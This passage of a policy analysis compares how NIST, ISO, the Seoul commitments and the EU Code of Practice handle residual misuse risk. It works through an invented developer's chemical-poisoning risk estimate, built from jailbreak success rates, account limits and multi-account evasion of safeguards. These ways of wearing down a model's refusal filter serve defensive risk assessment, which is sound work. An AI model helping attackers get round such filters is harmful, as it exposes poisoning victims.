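The records listed for Practice 5.2 are the level of access in each deployment and the "assessed misuse risks associated with each deployment". The list doesn't include the word "residual", but the phrase most likely refers to the risk with safeguards in place, since that is the subject of the practice. However, the first recommendation under Practice 5.3 is to assess residual risk by combining the "overall assessed misuse risk" with the mitigations, which suggests that the assessed misuse risk is the risk before mitigations. A developer could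 therefore record either figure under the same heading, and a reader might not be able to tell which it was. The developer could easily avoid this by recording both figures and labelling them.

### Acceptance without a method in the ISO standards

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to approve the acceptance of "residual AI risks". The standard does not prescribe how to calculate or express these risks, and its own list of terms has no entry for residual risk.

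Clause 6.1.2 of the standard that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted comes closest to a method for estimating the remaining risk. It requires an organisation to assess the potential consequences of its AI risks, their "realistic likelihood" where applicable, and the resulting levels of risk. This assessment comes before treatment, but an organisation could repeat it afterwards to find the level of risk that remains. Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment when significant changes occur. Installing a filter might count as a significant change, but the standard doesn't say so.

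The record-keeping requirements have the same gap. Clauses 8.2 and 8.3 require organisations to keep the results of all risk assessments and all risk treatments. "Filter installed, test passed" is arguably the result of a treatment, but it doesn't state the remaining level of risk. The guidance in Annex B suggests documenting predictable failures, their potential impacts and the measures taken against them, but not the risk that remains after those measures.

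Clause 6.1.3 has management approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks in the same sentence, while clause 8.3 covers carrying out the plan and verifying that it works. If a company follows that order, its managers accept a forecast of the residual risk. They might accept a "low" rating because the plan includes a filter that nobody has built yet. A careful company would estimate the risk again after testing and go back to the same managers if the new estimate was worse.

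For ISO/IEC 23894, the relevant advice is in ISO 31000. Clause 6.5.2 recommends that decision makers and other stakeholders know the nature and extent of the risk remaining after treatment, and that the organisation document that risk and keep it under review. Knowing the extent of the risk implies some estimate of it. ISO 31000 is clearer than ISO/IEC 42001 about writing the remaining risk down, although it only recommends doing so.

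### The Seoul wording and the Code's other name

The signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to set out what they will do if a model's risks meet or exceed their thresholds. This includes processes to further develop and deploy the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The promise to assess residual risk is explicit, so it is graded as required. The text doesn't define residual risk or set a format for the result, so a signatory's assessment could be a single sentence in meeting minutes.

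The wording also fits risk thresholds better than capability thresholds. A company can compare residual risk with a limit on risk. But if its threshold is a capability, such as guiding a novice through a synthesis, adding a filter leaves the model just as capable, and the company has to explain what it means for residual risk to be "below" that capability. It could sensibly state in advance how much risk it would tolerate from a model with the capability, but it would then be setting the limit on risk that it may have hoped to avoid.

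The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (Measure 3.4). Signatories use these estimates in the Model Report to compare risks with and without mitigations. The risk with mitigations is the residual risk, although the chapter does not use that phrase.

According to the chapter's glossary, "the model" generally includes every version that contributes to the risk, including advanced versions with few or no mitigations. The invented developer has such a version on its own servers, because it used one to obtain the 80% result. If someone stole it and put it online, neither the filter nor the identity checks would matter. An estimate under the Code should therefore include the chance of theft as well as the risk from the released version.

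Under Measure 3.4, an estimate may be a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers, words or both. The examples include a score of "moderate", a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Broad labels can defeat the purpose of the comparison in the Model Report by hiding the effect of mitigations. For example, a risk might fall sevenfold but be labelled "unlikely" both before and after mitigation.

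Two other provisions limit how vague a signatory can be. The estimation methods must be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could object to a one-word score where better methods exist. Signatories must also show how they reached a rating such as "moderate" by reporting the results of their risk modelling, which traces the paths by which harm could occur, and explaining their assumptions about how people will use the model.

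| Document | Estimate the residual risk | Write it down | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Implied | Recommended | Any |
| Generative AI Profile | Implied | Recommended, in part | Any |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Recommended | Recommended, for each deployment | Numbers, words or both |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (inferred from ISO 31000) | Implied | Recommended | Any |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Implied | Implied | Any |
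| Seoul commitments | Required | Implied | Any |
| EU Code | Required, under another name | Required | Score, matrix, distribution or other adequate format |

### From a success rate to a number of incidents

None of the seven documents contains a worked calculation, so the invented developer has to build its own. It needs four inputs:

- *N*, the number of people who try to misuse the model in a year, which it puts at 200
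- *k*, the number of tries each person gets, which is five, because the developer closes an account after five dangerous requests
- *p*, the chance that any one try succeeds, which is 3% according to the tests
- *h*, the share of those who get help who then cause a serious incident that would not have happened otherwise, which it puts at 1 in 1,000

A person fails on every try with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, if the tries are independent. Everyone else gets help at least once, so the residual risk is:

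*N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *h*

With these inputs, (1 − 0.03)^5 is about 0.86, so about 14% of the 200 people, or 28, get help from the model. If one in 1,000 of them causes a serious incident, the residual risk is 0.028 incidents a year, or roughly one every 35 years.

For the untreated risk, *p* is 80% and nobody closes any accounts. Almost all 200 people get help, which gives 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years.

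The mitigations cut the success rate of a single request about 27-fold, but they cut the risk only about sevenfold because people can keep trying. Five attempts with a 3% chance each are nearly as likely to produce a success as one attempt with a 15% chance. A developer that quoted only its test results would make its mitigations look almost four times as effective as they are. This is a good reason for the Code to call for a comparison of risks in addition to the scores.

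The result also has a range, because the 400 test requests were consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%. Between 16 and 47 people a year would get help at those rates, so the residual risk is between 0.016 and 0.047 incidents a year.

### Which inputs matter most

That range accounts only for chance in the choice of test requests. It assumes the other three inputs are exact, although two are judgements and the third depends on the account limit working. In Practice 1.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to recognise "areas of uncertainty and sensitivity" when they communicate their assessments. The simplest way to find these is to change one input at a time.

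| Change to the calculation | People helped in a year | Serious incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.028 |
| Each try succeeds 1.7% of the time | 16 | 0.016 |
| Each try succeeds 5.2% of the time | 47 | 0.047 |
| 400 people try instead of 200 | 57 | 0.057 |
| 1 in 500 of those helped causes an incident | 28 | 0.057 |
| Each person gets 50 tries instead of five | 156 | 0.156 |
| A person's five tries all succeed or all fail together | 6 | 0.006 |

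The number of tries has the largest effect. With 50 tries, 78% of the people get help, and the mitigations remove less than a quarter of the untreated risk. A person can get 50 tries by opening ten accounts, without a clever jailbreak. Only the identity checks could prevent this, and neither of the developer's test runs covered them. The estimate of 0.028 therefore depends heavily on checks that the developer has no evidence are effective. If the developer has a week of testing time left, it should probably spend it trying to open second accounts, because another 400 requests would only narrow a range that is already the better-known part of the calculation.

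The assumption that tries are independent is harder to judge because it could overstate or understate the risk. If the filter recognises what a person wants however they phrase it, trying again doesn't improve their chances. In the extreme case, only 3% of people ever get help, which is six people a year. But real attackers learn from refusals and share what works, so the fifth try may be more likely to succeed than the first. This learning could easily outweigh the filter's consistency, so the developer should not describe independence as a cautious assumption.

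The calculation also leaves out most of the severity. A poisoning that puts one person in hospital for a night and a poisoning that kills fifty each count as one serious incident. The result can be compared with the developer's limit, which uses the same unit, but it would not satisfy Measure 3.4 of the Code, which requires an estimate of severity as well as probability.

### The case for giving a number

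A sceptic might say that a figure built on two guesses is worse than no figure, because readers will trust its precision. NIST partly supports this view, warning that ways of measuring AI risk can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance". The assumption that 200 people a year will try to misuse the model is a guess. If the true number is 2,000, the residual risk is 0.28 and the original estimate was badly misleading.

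But a verbal rating depends on the same guesses. A team that calls the risk "low" has also made assumptions, perhaps without noticing, about how many people will try and how many will succeed. The critic who thinks 2,000 is more realistic can put that number into the formula and recalculate the risk, but can't do the same with a rating of "low". A verbal rating is better only when the team has no basis at all for an input, and then the team should call the risk unknown rather than low.

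A developer that states its estimate in numbers can also find out that it was wrong. If 200 people try and 28 succeed, about 172 accounts should reach the limit of five failed requests during the year. A log with 900 such accounts would show that the developer had misjudged either the number of people or the number of accounts each one opens. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to make this kind of check by comparing their measurements with what happened to similar models in use and recording how earlier predictions turned out.

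Counting actual poisonings is a much weaker check. If the estimate of 0.028 incidents a year is right, the chance of a year without one is about 97%. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 76%. A first year without a poisoning is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate was right, and a company that cites one in support of its safeguards overstates the evidence.

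### A model statement of residual risk

A useful statement lets a reader see what the number covers, redo the arithmetic and find the weakest assumption. The invented developer's could fit on one page:

> This statement covers serious poisonings (those that kill someone or put them in hospital) that would not have happened without the model, during one year of use through accounts on the developer's own service. It applies to the release version, which users cannot download or retrain, with its refusal training, filter, identity checks and five-request account limit all in operation. The estimated residual risk is 0.028 serious incidents a year, or about one every 35 years, compared with 0.2 a year without mitigations. The estimate assumes that 200 people try to misuse the model each year, that each makes no more than five tries, that each try has an independent 3% chance of success, and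 that one in 1,000 of the people who get help causes a serious incident. The first figure, 200 people, and the last, one in 1,000, are the developer's judgement. The residual risk could be between 0.016 and 0.047 a year, but this range reflects only the limited number of test requests (12 successes in 400), not possible errors in the assumptions. The result is most sensitive to the number of tries, and at 50 per person the estimate would be 0.156 a year. The developer has not tested whether a person can open several accounts or get past the identity checks, or measured how much attackers improve as they learn from refusals or share methods. The estimate leaves out theft of the version without safeguards, and the developer has not estimated how many people a single incident might harm.

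## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

The hypothetical developer has a written estimate of 0.028 serious poisonings a year, which is below the limit of 0.05. That isn't enough to accept the risk, because the developer still has to apply its safety margin and someone has to be accountable for the result.

A complete acceptance decision records who decided, what evidence they used, which limit they applied, why they decided as they did, and what date or event requires a new decision. The evidence and the limit come from earlier steps. The seven documents differ most on the other three parts, and on whether a company that finds too much risk has to stop.

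### Who decides

Of the seven documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 requires a particular approver for this decision, the "designated management" of clause 6.1.3. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted does not specify how senior those managers must be, and clause 5.3 leaves top management to assign responsibilities, so a company could designate the head of the team that built the system.

The AI RMF places responsibility at a more senior level, but only as a recommendation. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying a system. MEASURE 1.3 recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, but only in assessing the system. The decision to proceed falls under a separate outcome, MANAGE 1.1, which does not specify who makes it.

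Commitment 8 of the EU Code is the most elaborate. Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describe an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process.
- Executives who run the risky business, such as the head of research or of product, own the risks and manage them.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, including by conducting risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
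- An internal audit chief or similar figure assures the board that the process is adequate.

Commitment 8 does not specify who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The head of product could decide after receiving the chief risk officer's assessment. The signatory must describe in its Model Report how it reached the decision, so the AI Office would at least learn of this arrangement.

The other documents are less specific about who should decide. In Practice 2.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to plan how they will make deployment decisions but doesn't suggest who should make them. The Seoul signatories promised to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping their commitments. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 relies, recommends that a risk treatment plan name the people accountable for approving it.

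None of the seven documents forbids the team that built a model from accepting its risk. Letting the team decide can be argued for, because the builders know the model best and a manager who answers for both the product and its harms has reason to take both seriously. But the same team chose the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the assumption that 200 people will attempt misuse, and is badly placed to question them as a launch date approaches. It would be better for the builders to propose acceptance and write the reasons, and for an executive whose targets don't depend on the release to approve or refuse. The Code encourages this but doesn't require it. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include giving risk assessors enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

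### Whether the company has to stop

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers training and internal use, so it applies even if the signatory never releases the model.

If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must act before it proceeds. Samwald and colleagues list restricting, withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding mitigations, and repeating the assessment. Because foreseeable risks count, a company that knows a researcher will publish a way around its filter next month can't rely on this month's test.

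The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise. "In the extreme", the signatories undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. This is graded as required, although each company judges for itself whether it has met its thresholds.

AI 800-1 has the opposite default. Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed", so it could decide that neither is necessary and go ahead. The U.S. AI Safety Institute offers sensible alternatives to a full release, such as taking more time to improve the estimate, or a limited deployment that yields real-world evidence without much risk of misuse. The invented developer could release the model first to its thousand vetted chemists. One heading in an appendix tells developers to stop developing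 a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the text beside it only says that changing the plan or delaying development "may be appropriate". The draft is firmer about theft. If a model's safety depends on secrecy and unauthorised access becomes more likely, a developer that learns of this should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with the problem.

The AI RMF lists accepting a risk as one of four possible responses in MANAGE 1.3, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. MANAGE 1.3 does not limit acceptance to risks within the organisation's tolerance, but MEASURE 2.6 does, as does the framework's advice to stop development and deployment when, for example, catastrophic risks are present. For systems already in use, MANAGE 2.4 recommends assigning responsibility for deactivating those whose outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

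To put this advice into practice, the Generative AI Profile suggests, besides its minimum thresholds for go/no-go approval, a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) and criteria for deactivating one. Withdrawing a model that customers depend on is hard to improvise, so the plan has to specify who can order the withdrawal, including at night, and what customers will use instead.

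The ISO standards are weakest on this decision. ISO 31000 lists "retaining the risk by informed decision" among the treatment options. It recommends further treatment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and if no treatment changes the risk enough, it recommends recording the risk and keeping it under review. That may suit a film recommender, but it is poor advice for a model that could help with mass poisoning. ISO/IEC 42001 does not expressly stop managers from accepting a risk that is non-acceptable under their own criteria, but it implies a duty to stop, because accepting such a risk would make the criteria pointless.

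A company can also accept a risk by default, by releasing a model without deciding that its risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 rules this out for new models, but the Code makes an exception for older ones. Under Appendix 2.1, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a "safe reference model" without having gone through the full assessment. The signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a later model is no more capable than the reference model, and no riskier in other respects, the signatory is exempt from some duties for it, such as updating its Model Report every six months. This exception matters less each year, because the most advanced models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and could not qualify by comparison with them.

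### Reasons, and when they stop holding

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the signatory made the decision. The description must cover whether outsiders influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

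The conditions are the most useful of the three, because the company commits to them while it is still confident. Under Measure 7.6, Samwald and colleagues make any listed condition, if it occurs, a ground for updating the report and reassessing the model. A signatory could defeat the purpose by listing only improbable disasters, unless the AI Office noticed. Other grounds, such as new uses of the model and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the original tests, do not depend on the company's list. A signatory that changes the model in a way that requires an update must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

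Measure 1.3 applies the same idea to the signatory's safety framework. At least once every 12 months after a release, the signatory must assess whether the framework is still adequate for the year ahead and list any times it failed to follow the framework. This review can show that the criteria have gone out of date even though every model passed them, which model-by-model decisions would not reveal.

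The documentation for Practice 5.3 of AI 800-1 includes the basis for determining that the developer had adequately managed the risk. This is a request for reasons, though a much shorter one than the Code's. The AI RMF comes close to such a request when it describes measurement as a "traceable basis" for management decisions about trade-offs. The Playbook suggests documenting "risk acceptance procedures", which would show how a company accepts risks in general but not why it accepted a particular one. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a written justification for leaving out a control but not for accepting a risk.

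An approval under ISO/IEC 42001 also has no expiry date. Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. If new risks need treatment or existing treatments fail, the organisation must repeat the process in clause 6.1.3, which includes getting its managers' approval. The standard does not clearly cover accepted risks that later grow.

An expiry condition is of little use for an open-weight model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that once a model's weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing it are "severely limited". A company that publishes weights is in effect accepting the risk permanently, so it has good reason to use a larger safety margin.

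| Document | Named approver | Stop if risk exceeds the limit | Written reasons for acceptance | Later reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Recommended | Recommended | Implied | Recommended |
| Generative AI Profile | Implied | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Absent | Recommended, weakly | Recommended | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (inferred from ISO 31000) | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
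| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | Implied | Absent | Required |
| Seoul commitments | Implied | Required | Absent | Required, with no set interval |
| EU Code | Implied | Required | Required | Required |

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code complement each other. Under the standard, an auditor can find out who accepted a risk but perhaps not why. The AI Office receives the reasons for accepting a risk under the Code, but it has to rely on the company's account of who made the decision.

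### The invented developer decides

Under the doubling rule, the estimate of 0.028 becomes 0.056, which is over the limit of 0.05, so the developer must refuse release. Under the upper-end rule, the developer compares the top of the range, 0.047, with 0.05 and may release the model. The model, evidence and limit are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on which rule the developer committed to before testing.

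There is reason to refuse even though the central estimate is little more than half the limit. The untested identity checks might not stop people whose first account is closed from opening a second one. If they all did so, each person would have ten tries instead of five, and the estimate would rise to 0.053, which exceeds the limit even before any margin is added.

The developer leaves the rule alone and changes a mitigation. It will close accounts after four dangerous requests instead of five:

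200 × (1 − 0.97^4) × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.023

Doubling this gives 0.046, and the top of the range is now about 0.038, so the model meets both rules. If everyone opened a second account, the estimate would be 0.043, which is still within the limit. If everyone also opened a third, it would be 0.061.

Changing a mitigation after seeing the results is legitimate because it lowers the risk, whereas raising the limit would only make the same risk count as acceptable. Under the new mitigation, the developer will close more accounts belonging to innocent people, such as chemistry students whose questions the filter misclassifies. The developer also needs to check that accounts really do close after the fourth request. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to repeat the assessment.

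The decision could then read:

> The chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for the product or its sales, accepts an estimated residual risk of 0.023 serious poisonings a year from releasing the model through accounts on the developer's own service. The top of the estimate's range is 0.038, and twice the estimate is 0.046. Both are below the limit of 0.05, which the developer set before testing. The acceptance takes effect only if testers confirm that the identity checks stop people from opening more than two accounts. It lapses after six months, or earlier if more than 28 accounts in a month reach the four-request limit, someone publishes a way around the filter, or the developer connects the model to new tools. It does not cover the risk that someone steals the version without safeguards, which needs a separate decision before release.

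The same formula gives the figure of 28. If 200 people a year each use one account, about 15 accounts a month should reach the limit. If everyone who fails opens a second account, about 28 should. So the developer would learn that its assumption no longer held while the estimated risk was still below 0.05.

### Benefits and rivals' releases

The invented developer's record does not mention the model's potential benefits. NIST's Playbook describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 lists an increase in expected benefits among the factors that can affect risk tolerance, so a developer could tolerate more risk from a more useful model. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code do not mention benefits.

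Release decisions should take benefits into account, because refusing a release can also lead to deaths. A model that helps toxicologists find antidotes might prevent more deaths than it causes. But the people who benefit are mostly not the people a poisoner would harm, whereas a patient on an infusion pump both receives the drug and bears the risk. Benefits should therefore be considered when setting the limit, not used later to justify releasing a model that exceeds it.

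A rival's release raises a harder problem because AI 800-1 counts only marginal risk. If a rival releases a similar model, and half of the poisonings in the developer's original estimate would now happen anyway using that model, the developer's marginal risk falls from 0.028 to 0.014. That figure passes even when doubled, although the developer has not improved its safeguards.

The arithmetic is correct if the rival's model is already available and gives the same help, but not if the rival is only expected to release it. Even when correct, it can hide the total risk. If two companies offer equally helpful models, withdrawing either one would prevent few poisonings, because attackers would switch to the other. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero even though the two models together contributed to every incident. A developer that relies on a rival's release should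 therefore also report its estimate of absolute risk.

The Code makes one explicit allowance for other companies' releases. Under Commitment 6, a signatory need not apply the Code's security mitigations to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but it also means that one company's open release can reduce the security duties of many others.

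### How much reduction is enough

The invented developer stopped at four tries because that was enough to pass. It could have reduced the estimate further, to about 0.017 with three tries, 0.012 with two or 0.006 with one. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) makes a legal argument about whether a company may stop once a risk is acceptable or must keep reducing it. The paper discusses Article 9 of the Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and not the general-purpose models that the Code covers. Both regimes nevertheless depend on someone judging residual risk acceptable.

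The European Commission's original proposal for Article 9 required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this standard is unworkable because a company can always take one more measure. The hypothetical developer would have to go from four tries to three, then to one, and could still reduce the risk further by not releasing the model.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk. After the standard changed, the industry group for device certification bodies reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a standard that doesn't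 let companies consider cost encourages them to hide the trade-offs they make anyway. The consultants' advice shows that some people responded this way, but not how many.

They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which companies would reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and the remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". As in negligence law, a reasonableness standard lets a company weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. Suppose the change from five tries to four costs the invented developer €100,000 a year in lost customers. The change prevents about 0.005 poisonings a year, so each poisoning prevented costs about €20 million. The developer would have to defend its decision on whether to pay that, and critics could see the figure.

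One objection is that this price depends on the same guesses as the risk estimate. If 2,000 people a year attempt misuse instead of 200, the price falls to about €2 million, so a reasonableness standard may be no more predictable than "as far as possible". Another objection is that a company will give too little weight to harm to strangers, which is a reason for someone outside the company to set the value of preventing a poisoning.

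The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with the Parliament's "technically feasible", but left out the Parliament's "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable". The remaining risk must still be acceptable, as the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 9* explains, but the Act does not define "acceptable". Legal scholars disagree about what the new wording allows. Some think companies may weigh the cost of precautions, while others doubt that they may weigh a system's usefulness against its risks. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading "acceptable" through older principles of safety regulation, including the rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for costs but gives much more weight to reducing risk.

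The Code does not expressly require signatories to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable, so the invented developer could stop at four tries. Combining a fixed limit with the "reasonably practicable" rule would be stricter and, on balance, better. The developer could never exceed 0.05, however useful the model, and below that level it would still have to adopt any easy measure that meaningfully reduced the risk. For example, it would have to move to three tries unless it could show that the burden of doing so was far out of proportion to the benefit.

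Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values and therefore need guidance or involvement from regulators and a real contribution from the people affected. The Code does little to ensure this. A signatory's framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but a signatory could meet this requirement by stating that they have no influence. In the template *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which the evaluation organisation METR hosts, independent external assessment "may inform decisions".

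## Who receives the record and who checks it

The invented developer has a one-page statement of residual risk and a written decision to accept 0.023 serious poisonings a year. If both stay in the chief risk officer's files, nobody outside the company can question the guess that only 200 people a year will try to misuse the model. Publishing them would let outsiders redo the arithmetic, but someone independent would need access to the model to check whether it helps with only 3% of dangerous requests.

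### Documenting a risk without telling anyone

MANAGE 1.4 of the AI RMF recommends documenting the residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users, but it doesn't mention telling them. NIST seems to have assumed that users would be told, because its chapter on framing risk gives informing them as a reason to document residual risk. GOVERN 4.2 recommends that teams communicate widely about the impacts of their technology, and MANAGE 4.3 recommends telling affected communities about incidents and errors. An organisation could follow both recommendations without disclosing its estimate of residual risk. The Generative AI Profile has more advice on disclosing incidents.

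Customers need the estimate because their choices can make it wrong. Suppose a company builds a homework app on the invented developer's model and sends every student's questions through one business account. Closing that account after four dangerous requests would cut off all the students, so the developer makes an exception, and a poisoner who uses the app gets unlimited tries. The app's maker could prevent this by applying the four-request limit to each student, but only if it knows that the developer's estimate depends on that limit.

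Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls "available to interested parties, as appropriate". In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, interested parties include anyone whom a decision can affect, so a poisoner's potential victims qualify. The requirement covers only the controls, so a company could show a customer its list of filters without disclosing the residual risk that its managers accepted under the same clause. Because the controls need only be available "as appropriate", the company could also decide to show the customer nothing.

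Other parts of the standard leave similar discretion. Clause 7.4 requires the organisation to decide what it will communicate, when, how and with whom, but does not require it to tell outsiders anything in particular. The objective of the controls in section A.8 is to give interested parties the information they need to understand and assess the risks, but the controls themselves are narrower. They cover information for users, a way for people to report harm, a plan for telling users about incidents, and a record of the organisation's reporting obligations. These provisions at most imply that the organisation should disclose residual risk, and none provides for publication.

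ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 relies, is clearer about who should know the remaining risk. Its advice covers stakeholders, a term that includes people outside the organisation whom a decision can affect.

### Reports for the public

AI 800-1 gives fuller advice on publication than the other two NIST documents. Under Practice 7.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports with the methods and results of evaluations of capabilities, risks and mitigations, from both before and after deployment. The reports should also describe the safeguards, the internal process for deciding on deployment, and what companies that build on the model should do to manage misuse.

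Those results would naturally include residual risk, though Practice 7.1 doesn't use the term. Practice 7.2 is more specific and recommends that developers share with other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate, at least as much detail as the draft lists under "documentation" for each practice. Those lists include the assessed misuse risk of each deployment and the basis for finding it tolerable, so the maker of the homework app should learn both.

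Under Practice 6.3, the developer summarises "for internal use" the possible limitations of its evaluations and safeguards, along with any errors it has found in its disclosures. The developer can keep this summary private, though outsiders would probably learn more from it than from anything else in the file. A developer that finds an error in a published report should also correct it publicly, a step Practice 6.3 does not mention.

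The Seoul signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments, including the one to keep residual risks below their thresholds. A company could do this by describing how it assesses residual risk, without publishing the result. Signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should" still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company with no outside involvement could comply by saying so.

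### What reaches the AI Office

Only the EU Code requires companies to give the record to a regulator. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, and may redact that copy only if national security law requires it. If they update the report, they must give the office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Signatories do not have to wait for a reply before selling the model, so the office may read the report when the model is already on sale. If the office disagreed with a signatory's conclusions, it would have to use its powers under the AI Act to restrict the model.

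A signatory may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for accepting the risks, but it need not contain the evaluation results, the risk estimates, or the comparison of risks with and without mitigations. So for up to about three weeks, the office may have the argument for a release without most of the evidence.

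The full report contains the case for accepting the risks and material that helps the office check that case. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The invented developer's model helped with 12 of 400 requests, so five random samples would have about an 86% chance of missing all 12. The office can ask for more samples. The signatory must also provide any records of the model's actions that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which should include records of the 12 requests the model helped with.

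Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release and provide them on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, so the office could investigate an old decision after an accident.

The public receives much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company will decide first. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its mitigations, and it doesn't have to apply the Seoul test of whether secrecy is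 proportionate. It also doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model. The invented developer could probably comply by describing the risk of chemical misuse as "low" in its published summary and giving the figure of 0.023 only to the AI Office.

### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for each systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, for instance by using a larger safety margin.

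The exemption for failed searches is understandable because few people know both how to test a model and how to make a poison. But it could reward a half-hearted search. Measure 7.4 partly guards against this by requiring a company that used no outside evaluators to justify the exemption in its Model Report. A company that did use them must explain its choice and include any available reports from them, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

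Signatories must also describe the access and resources they gave the evaluators, or have the evaluators send that information directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting is better because a company has little incentive to report that it gave its evaluators too little time.

Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators receive free access after release, including access to chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before answering) where available. Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. Signatories may not train models on the tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the rules, which include not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data.

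A signatory may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This limit gives a company time to repair a filter before attackers read about the flaw, but not to suppress the finding. The weakness is that the Code requires access for an "adequate number" of evaluators without specifying a number.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly recommends, in Practice 6.4 of AI 800-1, that developers publish a promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith. It also recommends that developers consider giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

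### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's procedures, though customers may take it as proof that the company's model is safe. Clause 9.2 of the standard requires internal audits at planned intervals to establish whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own rules, and whether staff have put it into effect. The organisation must choose objective and impartial auditors and report their results to the relevant managers. Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the system using these results, monitoring data and the record of nonconformities. The required inputs don't include residual risk, so a chief executive could complete every review without seeing the figure that a designated manager accepted.

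An outside auditor checks that all this happens. Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors review the company's documents and preparations. In the second, they check whether staff follow the procedures. Auditors return at least once a year, and the certificate lasts three years.

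An auditor of the invented developer would ask for the risk criteria, the risk assessment, the treatment plan, the manager's approval and the filter's verification record. The auditor could find a serious failure this way, such as a release that no manager approved, but would not normally send the model any dangerous requests. The developer could receive the same certificate with a limit of five poisonings a year instead of 0.05, if it followed its procedures equally well.

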